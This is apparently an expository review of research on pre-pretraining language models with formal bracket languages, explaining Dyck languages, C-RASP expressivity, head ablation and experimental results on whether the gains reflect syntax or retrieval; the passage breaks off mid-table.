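# Transfer of circuits learned on formal languages to natural-language syntax in language models

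## Background on formal languages, attention heads and ablation

Pre-pretraining is a short phase of training on artificial symbol sequences, often strings of brackets, that comes before a language model's ordinary training on text. It can make the model better at predicting English than a model trained only on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) propose that learning to predict brackets forms attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one, and that the same heads serve English grammar after training on text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, confirm a gain in models of up to seven billion parameters but attribute it instead to a better ability to retrieve earlier parts of a long text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues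 (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, link the reported gains to the random initial values of a model's weights, and find no gain in text prediction when total computation is fixed and training on brackets leaves less of it for text. Chance variation between training runs may also account for some of the reported gains.

### Tokens, heads and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave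 each a probability of 0.025 would have a loss of 3.69.

Validation loss is the same quantity on text that the model did not see in training, and lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 3.78 is a perplexity of about 44, and a drop of 0.04 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 4%. Many of the gains in this dispute are that size or smaller.

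Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a feed-forward network. At every position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of the information stored there, and adds the result to the model's representation of the current position. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately, so information from earlier tokens can reach the current position only through a head. A model that predicts the right closing bracket, or a plural verb after a plural subject six words back, uses at least one head to fetch information about the earlier symbol. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Several of the early transfer experiments used models of the same size.

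A subnetwork is a chosen subset of a model's components, and in this literature usually a subset of its heads, say 72 of the 144. A circuit is a subnetwork together with an account of the computation its parts carry out. One could claim, for instance, that a head in an early layer finds the nearest unclosed bracket and a head in a later layer turns the kind of that bracket into a prediction of its partner. That would be a circuit. A list of heads that matter for brackets, with no account of what each does, is only a subnetwork, and a subnetwork is what Hu and colleagues identify. (The "circuits" in their title are a different thing. They belong to circuit complexity, a branch of theory that classifies problems by the logical circuits needed to solve them.)

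The standard way to find out whether a component matters is ablation, which means disabling it and measuring the change in performance. Suppose a model with eight attention heads has a validation loss of 3.00 on English, and disabling heads 2 and 5, which a researcher suspects are important, raises it to 3.60. Removing almost any part of a working model hurts it, so the researcher also disables randomly chosen pairs of heads, which raises the loss to 3.15 on average. Disabling heads 2 and 5 raises the loss by 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a random pair, and this difference is evidence that they matter more than most heads. It doesn't show what they do, which might be tracking agreement between subject and verb or something as general as copying the previous word.

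Hu and colleagues instead keep the suspect heads and disable the others by mean ablation, which replaces each disabled head's output with its average. A lower loss then indicates a more important set of heads. If the toy model above has a loss of 3.40 when only heads 2, 5, 7 and 8 are kept, and 3.90 when four randomly chosen heads are kept, the first set matters more to the model's performance.

### The bracket languages

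A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, so unlike English it has no borderline cases. Hu and colleagues tested four formal languages.

| Language | Rule | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | One kind of bracket, balanced and properly nested | `(()())` | `())(` |
| k-Dyck | k kinds of bracket; each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open | `([{}])` | `([)]` |
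| k-Shuffle Dyck | k kinds of bracket; each kind balances on its own, and different kinds may cross | `([{])}` | `([)])` |
| ww (the copy language) | Any string followed by an exact copy of itself | `123123` | `123321` |

A single counter is enough to check a 1-Dyck string. Reading from left to right, it adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The string is valid if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The invalid example has two brackets of each kind, but its count runs 1, 0, −1, 0 because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket left to match.

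The rule extends to several kinds of bracket in two ways. k-Shuffle Dyck keeps one counter for each kind, and each counter must pass the test separately. The name comes from the riffle shuffle of a deck of cards, since interleaving `()` with `[]` can give `([)]`. k-Dyck is stricter because each closing bracket must also match the most recent bracket still open, so after `([` only the square bracket may close. Every valid k-Dyck string is also valid in k-Shuffle Dyck, but `([)]` is valid only in 2-Shuffle Dyck and not in 2-Dyck.

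The names of these languages vary between papers. Stern and colleagues use "k-Dyck" for the shuffle variant, so their k-Dyck results concern crossing brackets. Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky earlier called the two languages NEST and CROSS.

### Nesting, crossing and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky set out in the 1950s, sorts formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. At the bottom are the regular languages, which need only a fixed, finite number of internal states. For example, *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023) uses a language in which a block of ten random tokens is immediately repeated. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens, there are 500¹⁰ possible blocks, so the number of states needed is very large but finite, and the language is regular. The similar copy language ww is not regular, because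 the string to be copied can have any length.

1-Dyck is not regular either, since brackets can nest to any depth and no fixed number of states can count them all. It belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages, which are generated by grammars whose rules each rewrite one symbol regardless of its neighbours. Two rules generate 1-Dyck: S may become (S)S, or S may become nothing. The corresponding machine has a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the item it stored last. To recognise k-Dyck, the machine pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it removes the top item if the two are of the same kind. Linguists treat k-Dyck as the model case of hierarchical structure because Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1959 that any context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and relabelling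 the symbols.

A stack cannot check brackets that cross. An example is the set of strings with n opening round brackets, then m opening square ones, then n closing round ones, then m closing square ones. When the first closing round bracket arrives, the records of the round brackets lie beneath those of the square ones. To reach them, the machine has to discard its count of the square brackets, so it cannot check the last block. Hu and colleagues use these strings to prove that 2-Shuffle Dyck is not context-free. The strings are exactly the intersection of 2-Shuffle Dyck with a certain regular language. Intersecting a context-free language with a regular one always gives a context-free language, but this intersection is not context-free, so 2-Shuffle Dyck cannot be either. It belongs to the third class, the context-sensitive languages, as does ww.

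These labels describe the ideal language, with unlimited depth. The code that Hu and colleagues published for k-Shuffle Dyck forces a bracket to close whenever sixteen are open, so a finite machine could recognize the strings it produces, though the machine would be enormous. The hierarchy also does not measure how difficult a language is for a transformer. k-Shuffle Dyck ranks above k-Dyck, but when there are two or more kinds of bracket, only k-Shuffle Dyck can be defined in C-RASP, a small counting-based programming language. For every C-RASP program, there is a transformer that can carry it out.

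English relative clauses can nest like brackets. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky give the phrase "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired", which becomes a sentence when a verb is added: "The lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired resigned." The subjects come in the order lawyer, man, dog, and their verbs in the reverse order, bit, hired, resigned. If each subject is an opening bracket and its verb is the matching closing bracket, the pattern is `([{}])`, a k-Dyck string. English speakers rarely nest these clauses more than two levels deep, but the grammatical rule sets no limit.

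Swiss German has cross-serial dependencies, in which the links between nouns and verbs cross. In a subordinate clause meaning "that we helped Hans paint the house", the word order is roughly "that we Hans the house helped paint". "Hans" goes with "helped", which puts it in the dative case, and "the house" goes with "paint", which puts it in the accusative, so the pairs follow the pattern `([)]`. Stuart Shieber proved in 1985 that no context-free grammar can describe Swiss German, because such chains can grow without limit. Hu and colleagues count only a few phenomena in natural language as needing more than context-free power. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky count more, including pronouns and links between sentences, which also need not nest.

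Bracket strings share with English the pairing of distant symbols and, in some bracket languages, the nesting of those pairs. They have no words, parts of speech, or agreement in number or case. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, add that k-Shuffle Dyck lacks the asymmetric structure of real phrases, in which one word, the head, governs the others. Any transfer from brackets to grammar would have to depend on the few properties they share.

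### Pre-pretraining and how researchers score it

A model with random weights first learns to predict the next bracket in program-generated bracket strings, then continues training on natural language. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, the bracket phase for k-Shuffle Dyck lasted 500 steps, where each step updates the weights once on a batch of about 65,000 tokens. Natural-language training took 10,000 steps on C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages. The model, Pythia-160M, is an open research model with 160 million parameters. It trained on about 33 million tokens of brackets and over 650 million tokens of English.

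Hu and colleagues transfer all the weights, while Stern and colleagues transfer only the body of the transformer. The latter reinitialize the output layer and the table that turns tokens into vectors, because their bracket vocabulary is far smaller than the English one. In both cases, the model starts the second phase with no knowledge of English words. Any benefit must therefore come from how the network relates positions to one another, or from something less interesting, such as better-scaled weights.

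For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained models with no bracket phase, with a first phase on random symbols, and with a first phase on extra English text. The bracket phase adds 500 training steps, and the English control shows how much models would improve from 500 more steps on any sensible data.

Besides validation loss, two tests recur. The first is BLiMP, a set of pairs of English sentences that differ minimally, one grammatical and one not. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not, because "ever" needs a licensing word such as "only". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. Hu and colleagues classify 27% of the pairs as concerning morphology, the forms of words, and the rest as concerning syntax and semantics.

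The other test, verbatim retrieval, measures memory for the preceding text. In one item, Mary writes down the list "window, door, roof" before a meeting, takes a coffee break, and reads the list again when she returns. A model that uses the context should predict the second "window, door, roof" with near certainty. Yamaguchi and colleagues score the test by the average loss over the whole passage, where lower is better. Because most words in the passage are not repeats, a lower score could come from better retrieval or from better prediction of the sentences in between.

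To put a price on the bracket phase, Hu and colleagues borrow the marginal rate of substitution from economics, where it says how much of one good a buyer would give up for a unit of another. Here it is the number of natural-language steps that one step of pre-pretraining saves. Suppose a model that trains only on text reaches a certain loss after 10,000 steps, and a model with 500 steps of brackets reaches the same loss after 6,000 steps of text. The 500 bracket steps have replaced 4,000 text steps:

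(10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8

The saving in total training is smaller, because the bracket steps also count toward the total. The second model took 6,500 steps in all, compared with 10,000 for the plain model, which is a saving of 35%. In general, if x is the number of bracket steps, and y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of text steps for the plain model and the second model, the rate is (y₁ − y₂)/x and the saving is 1 − (y₂ + x)/y₁. When the rate is exactly 1, the two models take the same total number of steps.

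A large rate of substitution can reflect a very modest improvement in the model, because the loss falls slowly late in training and a model slightly ahead in loss can be thousands of steps ahead. For Pythia-160M, k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss on text from 3.780 to 3.741, about 1%, yet Hu and colleagues report a rate of 7.15, which amounts to some 3,600 of the 10,000 steps. The same effect magnifies noise. Mita and colleagues repeated the k-Shuffle Dyck phase on a one-billion-parameter model with three random seeds and found a rate of 15.6 ± 3.31.

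### Transfer studies before 2025

The idea that artificial data could prepare a network for language is older than the term pre-pretraining. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, on piano music, Java code, random words or paired symbols. They then froze the weights and let the networks relearn only their word vectors on Spanish, so anything the networks did with Spanish word order had been learned from the earlier data. The perplexity on Spanish was 493 after random words, 256 after music and 139 after code, compared with 85 for networks that had trained on English text. Paired symbols also helped a great deal, with a perplexity of 171 when the pairs were nested and 170 when they could cross. That difference is well within the noise, so the test detected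 no added benefit from nesting.

Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained transformers on artificial data and tested them on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. The models did better when the training data had longer-range dependencies between tokens, but they were prone to pick up spurious correlations in the English tasks.

Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, thought that the notation in the 2020 design might have hidden the value of nesting. In the older corpora the same number opened and closed a pair, whereas in real sentences the two ends of a dependency are usually different words, as with "I" and "am". When Ri and Tsuruoka gave the two ends different symbols, nested pairs transferred to English better than crossing ones. With the old notation they found no clear difference, as in the 2020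 study. The choice of control also matters, because networks trained on tokens drawn independently at random did worse on English than networks with untouched random weights, especially the LSTMs. Training on sequences without any structure seems to teach a network to ignore its context.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky returned to the question in 2023. They trained a GPT-2-sized transformer on a billion tokens of each artificial language and then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese and Basque, this time without freezing the weights. In all three natural languages, crossing brackets worked best, followed by nested brackets, the ten-token repetition and random tokens. They had matched the distances between paired brackets in the two bracket languages, so longer dependencies cannot explain the advantage of crossing. Adding 1% crossing pairs to the nested language improved perplexity by 5 points on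 average, and adding 10% improved it by 9.

All four studies found that structured sequences work better than random ones. They give three different answers on how nesting compares with crossing, and because they also differ in architecture, notation and whether the weights stay frozen, it is unclear which difference changed the result. None of them tested which heads or layers were responsible for the gain. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky scored their 2023 models only on perplexity, and list this as a limitation because perplexity does not show which parts of a language a model has learned better. Ri and Tsuruoka also found that networks trained on nested pairs kept more information about neighbouring tokens in their output.

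## The view that models reuse a syntax subnetwork

Hu and colleagues asked which formal languages best prepare a transformer for English. Earlier transfer studies had compared languages by structure, such as whether brackets nest or cross. Hu and colleagues argue that the transformer's limits matter too. Transformers learn some context-free languages but fail on some regular ones, even though regular languages rank lower in the Chomsky hierarchy. A transformer could therefore learn little from a language that closely resembles English.

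Their *expressivity hypothesis* is that a formal language gives a model a helpful bias if the language is hierarchical and definable in C-RASP. They call a language hierarchical if its dependencies can nest inside one another. k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck qualify, but ww does not, because the dependencies between its two halves all cross.

Under Hu and colleagues' *subnetworks hypothesis*, attention heads that form during the bracket phase later represent the hierarchical structure of natural language. The benefit could instead come from computations spread over all the heads, or from other components, and they use head ablation to distinguish these possibilities. They report that the heads a model relied on for brackets matter more for English than randomly chosen heads do.

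This view would explain why training on strings without words could help with English. Much of English syntax consists of links between distant words, which web text mixes with vocabulary, facts and style. Bracket strings contain little besides long-distance links, so a model cannot predict them well without learning to track which brackets are still open. If attention heads that do this already exist when training on text begins, the model mainly has to learn which words open a dependency and which close it.

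If this view is right, bracket languages should help, but the copy language and random strings should not. k-Shuffle Dyck should help more than k-Dyck, which is very similar but lies outside C-RASP. Strings that imitate the local patterns of brackets without obeying the rule should help less than real bracket strings.

### FO(M) and C-RASP

FO(M), short for first-order logic with majority, defines a language by counting the positions in a string that satisfy some condition. The strings with exactly three a's, for example, are those that satisfy

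#i ≤ n [Qₐ(i)] = 3

where n is the length of the string and Qₐ(i) is true when the symbol at position i is an a. FO(M) is an upper bound on transformers: for any language that a transformer recognizes, some FO(M) formula defines it. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The converse may fail, so there may be FO(M) formulas that no transformer can carry out.

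C-RASP is a restricted form of FO(M). *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) proves that for every language a C-RASP program defines, there is a transformer that recognizes it at any input length. The languages transformers can recognize therefore lie between C-RASP and FO(M). The paper also proves that any transformer with fixed-precision numbers, the kind that real computers run, has an equivalent C-RASP program.

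A transformer can use attention to count. Suppose each position holds a 1 where some condition is true and a 0 elsewhere. A head that gives equal weight to every position up to the current one outputs the average, which is the count divided by the number of positions. Feed-forward networks can then add, subtract and compare such counts. Yang and Chiang build their transformers from these two steps.

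1-Dyck needs only counts. Write #[open] for the number of opening brackets up to and including the current position, and #[close] for the number of closing ones. A string belongs to 1-Dyck if, at its last position,

#[open] = #[close]  and  #[ #[close] > #[open] ] = 0

The left half requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The right half counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and requires that count to be zero. The counts for the invalid string `())(` are as follows.

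| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string passes the left half but fails the right half because of the violation at position 3. A transformer could do this by counting brackets with one layer of heads and counting violations in a later layer. For k-Shuffle Dyck, the program applies the same formula to each kind of bracket separately and requires it to hold for every kind.

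k-Dyck is harder, because each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. In `([{}])` the number of open brackets after each symbol runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The `]` at position 5 brings the depth down to 1, so its partner is the latest opening bracket that had raised the depth to 2, which is the `[` at position 2. Finding it means comparing the depth at one position with the depth at another. FO(M) allows such comparisons, but in C-RASP every condition may refer to only one position.

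### Why k-Dyck and ww fall outside C-RASP

The proof that no C-RASP program can avoid this restriction uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. Alice has the first part of a string and Bob has the rest. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must decide whether the whole string belongs to the language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that if a C-RASP program defines the language, Alice's message only needs to grow logarithmically with the length of the string.

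A C-RASP program keeps a fixed number of counts, however long the string. If Alice holds the first part of the string and Bob holds the rest, Alice can send Bob the value of each count at the end of her part, and Bob can continue the counts through his. He doesn't need to see her symbols because no condition relates one of his positions to one of hers. Sending a count up to n takes about log₂ n bits.

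Suppose Alice holds 1,000 opening brackets, each of one of 64 kinds. In 64-Dyck, only one sequence of 1,000 closing brackets completes her string, and it is different for every string she might hold. Bob therefore needs to know all her brackets in order, which takes six bits each, or 6,000 bits. For a million brackets he would need six million bits. The number of bits grows in proportion to the length, far faster than the logarithm, so 64-Dyck is not definable in C-RASP. The same argument covers every k-Dyck with at least two kinds of bracket. In 64-Shuffle Dyck the order does not matter, so Alice can send just the number of open brackets of each kind, which takes at most 640 bits for 1,000 brackets and 1,280 for a million.

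The copy language fails in the same way as k-Dyck. If Alice has the first half of the string, Bob cannot check that his half is an exact copy unless she sends him all of hers.

The proof that k-Dyck lies outside C-RASP depends on unlimited depth. Hu and colleagues matched the depths of k-Dyck to those of k-Shuffle Dyck, which their code caps at 16 open brackets. With that cap and 64 kinds of bracket, Alice needs only about 96 bits to describe the open brackets in order, however long the string. The proof therefore does not apply to strings like those the models trained on, though such strings might still be undefinable in C-RASP for some other reason.

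### From longer strings to better transfer

Definability in C-RASP matters for learning English indirectly, through length generalization, the ability of a model trained on short strings to handle longer ones. Transformers do this inconsistently. For instance, a transformer trained to copy short strings often fails on longer ones that contain repeated substrings.

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner can generalize to longer strings. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on all strings up to length n/2, preferring the simplest as measured by such things as the size of the weights and the number of layers and heads. If a single algorithm of a certain form, such as a C-RASP program, solves the task at every length, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. Ordinary training does not follow this procedure, but the theory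 predicted both the successes and the failures of trained transformers in experiments on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

Theorists still rely on this framework. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for transformers of the kind used in language models. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), it is the most predictive account of length generalization so far, but no algorithm can compute, for C-RASP in general, how long the training strings must be before the guarantee takes effect.

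Hu and colleagues suggest that if transformers generalize well on C-RASP languages, they may learn the underlying mechanisms more robustly, and that robust mechanisms should transfer more reliably. This conjecture goes beyond the theorem, which is about longer strings of the same language, not transfer to English. A model might also learn an imperfect rule for k-Dyck, one that fails on very long or deep strings, and still gain from it on English, where nesting is shallow.

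### The 160-million-parameter experiment

Hu and colleagues generated the three Dyck languages for the main experiment by opening or closing a bracket with equal probability at each step, and cut the strings off at 2,048 symbols. k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck had 64 kinds of bracket, or 128 symbols, and ww also had 128 symbols.

For each language they tried four lengths of the first phase, from 500 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 260 million tokens. Past a certain length, more training on brackets made the transfer worse. The best length was 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and 1,000 for k-Dyck, while training on ww did not help at any length. The random and English controls all ran for 500 steps.

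The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose over the first 1,000 steps of each phase. A 500-step first phase therefore ended while the rate was still rising, and the rate reset to its starting value when training on C4 began. This also happened to the control models that spent the first phase on English, so their training differs from training on English for 500 more steps.

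The table gives the results after 10,000 steps on C4, with each formal language at its best length. The last column is the marginal rate of substitution.

| First phase | Loss on C4 | BLiMP | Retrieval loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 ± 0.016 | 0.717 ± 0.004 | 3.373 ± 0.014 | 3.01 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 ± 0.016 | 0.719 ± 0.003 | 3.338 ± 0.019 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 ± 0.014 | 0.718 ± 0.007 | 3.297 ± 0.012 | 7.15 |
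| ww | 3.792 ± 0.018 | 0.714 ± 0.003 | 3.341 ± 0.021 | −0.25 |
| None | 3.780 ± 0.018 | 0.710 ± 0.011 | 3.393 ± 0.003 | n/a |
| Extra English (C4) | 3.754 ± 0.017 | 0.710 ± 0.003 | 3.354 ± 0.005 | 6.65 |
| Random binary | 3.810 ± 0.015 | 0.712 ± 0.004 | 3.416 ± 0.016 | −6.60 |
| Random integers | 3.798 ± 0.015 | 0.712 ± 0.006 | 3.409 ± 0.006 | −5.97 |

Hu and colleagues print the ± values without defining them or saying how many runs they cover. If they are spreads between runs, the 0.039 drop in loss from k-Shuffle Dyck, compared with no first phase, is more than twice the spread. The ranking broadly fits the first half of the expressivity hypothesis. All three Dyck languages lowered the loss, while ww and both kinds of random string raised it. The random-string results rule out the idea that any first phase helps, whatever the data.

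The comparison with extra English is much closer. Five hundred steps of English lowered the loss by 0.026, two thirds of the gain from k-Shuffle Dyck, and the gap of 0.013 is smaller than the spread of either result. The selection procedure also slightly favours k-Shuffle Dyck, because Hu and colleagues chose the best of four lengths for each formal language by its loss on C4, the same measure the table reports, but ran the English control at only one length.

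In the English control, 500 steps of English in a separate first phase replaced about 3,300 ordinary steps, a rate of 6.65. The rate would be about 1 if a step of English had the same effect wherever it came in training. For k-Shuffle Dyck, the first phase replaced about 3,600 ordinary steps. Including the first phase, total steps fell by 31% for k-Shuffle Dyck, 28% for English and 26% for k-Dyck. Most of the reduction from k-Shuffle Dyck therefore also occurs with English, so it does not require heads that learned syntax from brackets. The second learning-rate warm-up, which every model with a first phase received, may be one cause. It cannot fully explain the reduction, because a first phase on random strings did harm despite the same warm-up.

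Hu and colleagues also measured the share of documents in the C4 validation set that the model predicted better than a model with no first phase. The share was 99.8% after k-Shuffle Dyck, so the gain, though small, extends to nearly all documents. It was 99.2% after extra English, so the two again differ little.

### Grammar and retrieval

The subnetworks hypothesis is about syntax, so training on brackets should improve a model's BLiMP score. All four formal languages raised the score, and extra English did not. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that brackets change how a model generalizes as well as lowering its loss, and they suggest that the bracket phase creates representations suited to hierarchical structure. If so, the English control does not count against the hypothesis, because it shows that English text and brackets improve a model in different ways.

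However, the differences are very small. k-Shuffle Dyck scored 0.718 and the plain model 0.710, and this gap of 0.008 is smaller than the plain model's spread of 0.011. ww gained 0.004 although it has no nesting and made the loss worse, and even the random strings scored 0.002 higher than no first phase.

The results for individual grammatical phenomena are hard to reconcile with a pure syntax account. After training on k-Shuffle Dyck, the largest gain, from 51.7% to 58.3%, was on negative polarity items such as "ever". These depend on a licensing word, which fits the hypothesis, but ww raised the same category to 56.8%. The next largest gain, from 87.9% to 92.1%, was on irregular word forms such as "broke" and "broken", which have little to do with nesting. Subject–verb agreement rose by 1.3 points. Filler-gap dependencies, in which a word like "who" at the front of a clause belongs to an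 empty place later in it, are among the most bracket-like patterns in English, but accuracy on them fell from 70.5% to 68.9%. That fall may well be noise, as may any difference of a point or two in a single category.

Retrieval gives the clearest result. k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss on passages with repeated word lists by 0.096 relative to no first phase, many times the spread of the plain model, and it beat extra English by 0.057 and k-Dyck by 0.041. Judging by the printed spreads, all three gaps exceed the noise. k-Shuffle Dyck, the bracket language that did best on the hypothesis's own terms, therefore stands out on memory for earlier tokens but barely on grammar, a result that Yamaguchi and colleagues later used.

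### How much C-RASP matters

k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck form the cleanest test of the C-RASP half of the hypothesis, since the two corpora match in depth and vocabulary. On loss they differ by 0.002 and on BLiMP by 0.001, with k-Dyck ahead on BLiMP. k-Shuffle Dyck is clearly better only on retrieval. It also reached its best result in half as many steps, which accounts for its rate being twice as high. Multiplying each rate by the length of the first phase gives about 3,570 text steps saved in both cases.

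1-Dyck also weakens the case for C-RASP. It is both hierarchical and definable in C-RASP, yet its loss of 3.760 is higher than that of k-Dyck, which is hierarchical but not definable in C-RASP. Perhaps a language with two symbols is too simple to teach a model much, in which case the number of bracket types matters more than definability. The only harmful language in the set that is outside C-RASP is ww, which also lacks hierarchy, so its failure could come from either property.

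Hu and colleagues conclude that their results support the importance of hierarchical structure but offer only "modest support" for the C-RASP condition. They add that a more precise description of which languages help may exist, and that finding it would take experiments with more than four languages.

Mita and colleagues have since added another case, MP-Struct Core, a language that puts marker tokens directly beside each bracket to show which brackets belong together. They argue that this language is not definable in C-RASP, because its rule ties each marker to the position next to it and C-RASP conditions cannot refer to two positions at once. MP-Struct Core was nevertheless more efficient than k-Shuffle Dyck. Mita and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation of Hu and colleagues, who described a tendency and did not claim that languages outside C-RASP must fail.

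The counterexample, MP-Struct Core, shows that a language need not be definable in plain C-RASP to transfer. It does not show that a language can transfer well when a transformer cannot learn it robustly. Plain C-RASP models a transformer with no information about position. In the version of the theory that Huang and colleagues developed for transformers with positional encodings, attention can depend on the distance between nearby positions, so a rule about neighbouring tokens is no obstacle.

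### Imitation strings and the number of brackets

A model might benefit from bracket strings without learning their rule. Neural networks tend to learn simple statistics first, and in a string of brackets some symbols are much more likely than others to follow a given symbol. To test whether such local patterns explain the gain, Hu and colleagues trained three statistical models on their k-Shuffle Dyck corpus and used each to generate a new corpus of the same size. The unigram model recorded only how often each symbol occurs, the bigram model how often it follows a given symbol, and the trigram model how often it follows a given pair.

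A trigram imitation looks right in any window of three symbols. For example, it often closes a bracket immediately after opening it, as the real strings do. But it has no record of the symbols before that window, so over longer stretches it closes brackets that were never opened and leaves others unclosed.

All three imitations transferred less well than real k-Shuffle Dyck. The unigram version transferred worst, followed by the bigram and then the trigram. Hu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the language matters beyond its local statistics, though the improvement from unigram to trigram suggests that local statistics explain part of the benefit.

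This is good evidence that patterns spanning more than three symbols contribute to the gain, but weaker evidence that hierarchy does. To predict k-Shuffle Dyck well, a model has to remember which kinds of bracket have occurred and which are still open, and the imitation strings remove both the rule and the need for that memory. A control that required long-range memory but had no nesting would separate the effect of memory from that of hierarchy. The copy language comes closest. It did badly on loss, but it lowered the retrieval loss from 3.393 to 3.341, almost as much as k-Dyck did.

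Hu and colleagues also tested 32, 128 and 256 kinds of bracket, besides the 64 used in the main experiments. The model with 128 kinds did best on loss, BLiMP and retrieval, so the main results may understate what k-Shuffle Dyck can do. Such searches take a lot of compute because each setting requires training a new language model, and they did not tune the other languages this way.

### The one-billion-parameter run

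The largest experiment used Pythia-1B, trained on 1.63 billion tokens of C4 over 25,000 steps. The bracket phase was again 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck, with less than 2% as many tokens as the C4 text. The model trained on brackets first did better than both the plain model and the English control on loss, BLiMP and retrieval. It reached the plain model's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer, and Hu and colleagues give the rate of substitution as 17.3.

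The rate rose from 7.15 to 17.3 mostly because the large model trained longer on text, not because brackets become more valuable as models grow. The same 500 bracket steps saved about 36% of 10,000 text steps in the small model and about 35% of 25,000 in the large one. This steady proportion is notable because a head start from 30 million tokens could easily have disappeared over a billion tokens of text.

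The 33% saving is relative to a model with no first phase. At 160 million parameters, the English control achieved most of the corresponding saving, and Hu and colleagues do not report the control's saving at one billion. It is therefore unclear how much of the 33% saving is due to the brackets.

The size of the gain over a plain model has some independent support. Mita and colleagues found a rate of 15.6 at the same scale, which is close to 17.3. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters did significantly better on web text, code and informal mathematics when as little as the first 0.1% of their training data came from formal languages and other simple algorithms. Stern and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain in text prediction under a fixed compute budget.

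Hu and colleagues find it surprising that data from a different distribution can speed up learning more than the same amount of English. They suggest that training on brackets gives the model weights that are a good starting point for learning natural language. Those weights could contain reusable syntax heads, but they could also help for other reasons. One may be better recall from context. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that training on Dyck strings raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a needle-in-a-haystack task, which requires a model to recall one item from a long context but requires no grammar.

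## The view that models learn to retrieve earlier tokens, not grammar

The main alternative to the view that brackets teach a model syntax is that they teach it to recall earlier tokens better. On this view, training on brackets gives a model practice at finding one particular token among hundreds of earlier ones. The same skill helps with English whether or not the link between tokens is grammatical, since predicting text well requires both connecting a pronoun to its noun and remembering a name from two paragraphs ago. Most of the argument comes from two 2026 studies. Mita and colleagues aimed to make the first phase of training more like human grammar, and Yamaguchi and colleagues aimed to check whether the gains last in larger models.

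### Sequences built from a theory of syntax

Mita and colleagues based their design on the Minimalist Program, a theory of syntax that Chomsky set out in the 1990s. It derives sentences with a few operations. Merge joins two items into a phrase. Agree copies a feature such as number, so that a plural subject gets a plural verb. Move shifts a phrase to another position and leaves a silent trace where it started. In "What did the girl see?", "what" is the object of "see" but has moved to the front.

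Their generator, MP-Struct, builds a clause in four steps.

1. It picks a verb, two nouns and two determiners, and merges them into a verb phrase with a subject and an object.
2. It adds a tense element, T, and gives it the subject's number.
3. It moves the subject in front of T and leaves a trace behind. In about one clause in five it also moves a noun phrase to the very front, as in a question.
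4. It writes the tree out as a string of labelled brackets and deletes the words.

In simplified form, "The dogs chase a cat" becomes

`[CP C [TP DP:plural T:plural [VP trace V DP:singular]]]`

where CP, TP, VP and DP are the labels for a clause, a tense phrase, a verb phrase and a noun phrase. A model that trains on such strings can learn that a plural subject calls for a plural T, but it never sees a word.

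Mita and colleagues gave Pythia-1B 500 steps of each language, followed by 25,000 steps of C4, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| First phase | Rate of substitution | Training steps saved | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.758 |
| Random symbols | no saving | no saving | 0.761 |
| 1-Dyck | no saving | no saving | 0.759 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 15.6 ± 3.31 | 29% ± 6.8 | 0.764 |
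| MP-Struct | 15.3 ± 2.86 | 29% ± 5.7 | 0.755 |
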